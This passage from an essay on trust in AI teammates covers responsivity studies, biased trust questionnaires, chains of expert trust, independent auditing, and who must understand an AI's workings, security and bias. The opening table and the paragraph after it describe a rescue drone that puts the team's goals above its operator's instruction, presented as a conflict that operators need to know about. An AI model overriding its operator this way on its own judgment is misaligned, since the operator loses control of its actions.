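| Prioritisation | It puts the team's goals first, even if the operator wants something else. |

The last criterion can conflict with directability. If the operator tells the drone to stay over one house but the rescue commander wants it to search the whole street, a drone that follows the team's goals will not follow the operator's instruction. Operators need to know in advance whose instructions take priority, or they may mistake this for a fault or an attack.

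Researchers have only begun to test responsivity. In *Validating a Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument for AI-Embedded Systems*, Lee, Chiou and colleagues (2025) turned the criteria into a rating scale. In a survey, machines scored significantly higher when they did tasks that suited them. The team also designed an experiment in which 110 people search hundreds of news documents for a terrorist threat with help from a more responsive or a less responsive language model. In the pilot, the more responsive version scored higher on responsivity. This shows that the scale can detect a difference the researchers built in, but not that responsivity improves trust or performance.

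Some trust questionnaires could make responsivity look more effective at building trust than it is. On one scale in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), a study of responsive robots, participants rate what percentage of the time the robot was dependable and reliable, but also how often it was responsive and supportive and gave feedback. A robot that responds more will score higher on this scale even if people are no more willing to depend on it.

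Responsivity can also lead people to trust a machine when it is wrong. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers varied how competent and attentive a robot was during a search task, then tested whether people would follow its wrong advice on an unfamiliar reasoning puzzle. The paper's subtitle summarizes the result as "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". An AI that adapts well to its teammate may therefore need closer checks on its accuracy, because the teammate may be less inclined to make them.

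### Relying on someone who understands

People could trust an AI teammate they don't understand if testers, auditors or their employer understood it for them, just as most people drink tap water without testing it because they rely on water companies and inspectors. Nguyen, drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, describes how such trust can pass along a chain of experts. Anyone can see that bridges stay up, so they have reason to trust engineers. Engineers know enough to judge materials scientists, who can judge applied physicists, who can judge theoretical physicists. People can then trust theoretical physicists whose work they could never assess.

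This works only if the chain starts with something outsiders can judge. People without expertise often choose the wrong test. According to Nguyen, non-climbers tend to think steep overhangs with big leaps are the hardest climbs, while many of the hardest need small, delicate movements. Someone choosing an AI teammate could make a similar mistake by picking the one that scores highest on a famous test that has little to do with their work.

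Another problem is that auditors need oversight too. O'Neill asks of auditors, examiners and police, "but are they trustworthy?", and concludes that no system of checks can remove the need for trust. Nguyen similarly argues that the public must decide whether to trust expert regulators or demand transparency from them. Regulators may also hope for well-paid jobs in the industry they oversee.

Using several auditors helps only if they work independently. If each auditor has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw, two who test an AI separately, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will both miss it 4% of the time. If the second only reads the first one's report and agrees, the chance is still 20%. O'Neill makes a similar point about news, that buying extra copies of a newspaper does not make a story more credible.

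In what O'Neill calls "intelligent accountability", people account for their work to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess it, instead of to distant officials who count whatever is easy to measure. This suggests what to look for in an AI's auditors, who would also need the power to withdraw the AI from use and would have to test it again after important changes. A user who relies on them still has to know which tasks the tests covered.

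### Who needs to understand what

How much users can leave to others differs between an AI's workings, its security and its bias.

| | What the user needs to know | What someone accountable needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Workings | What the AI will do, what it takes into account and when it tends to fail | How it produces its answers, as far as anyone can tell, and whether its explanations are faithful |
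| Security | What an attack might look like, what to do about one and whether one has happened | How attackers could get in, whether they have, and whether a repair worked |
| Bias | Which cases need a second look and how to report a concern | How error rates differ between groups, and why |

Users can leave most of an AI's workings to others, but when they have information the AI lacks, they need to know what information it uses. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, no auditor could have told participants in advance which recommendations to overturn based on the personality ratings. Users with no extra information have less need to understand how the AI works, because an accurate record of when it is right would be almost as useful.

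Security is the clearest case for relying on specialists, because few users could judge whether a drone's defences are sound, and an attacker may control what the drone displays. But specialists may be far away when an attack begins. The navigators in the Arizona experiment needed only to recognise the wrong course and know whom to tell, without knowing how someone could hijack the pilot. Warnings should also reach users by a route that does not pass through the AI, such as a call from the security team.

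One user usually sees too few cases to detect bias, so someone has to compare results across many users. That auditor needs more than statistics. Nguyen describes "intimate reasons", which only people with a shared experience can fully appreciate, and suggests that members of an oppressed group may notice harms that others overlook or think minor, as Black participants sometimes did in the Penn State experiments. An auditor who has never faced such harms might measure the wrong thing, so people from the groups an AI could harm should help choose what the audit measures. People the AI judges, such as job applicants, may never see the system, and they need a way to challenge its decisions without having to understand it.
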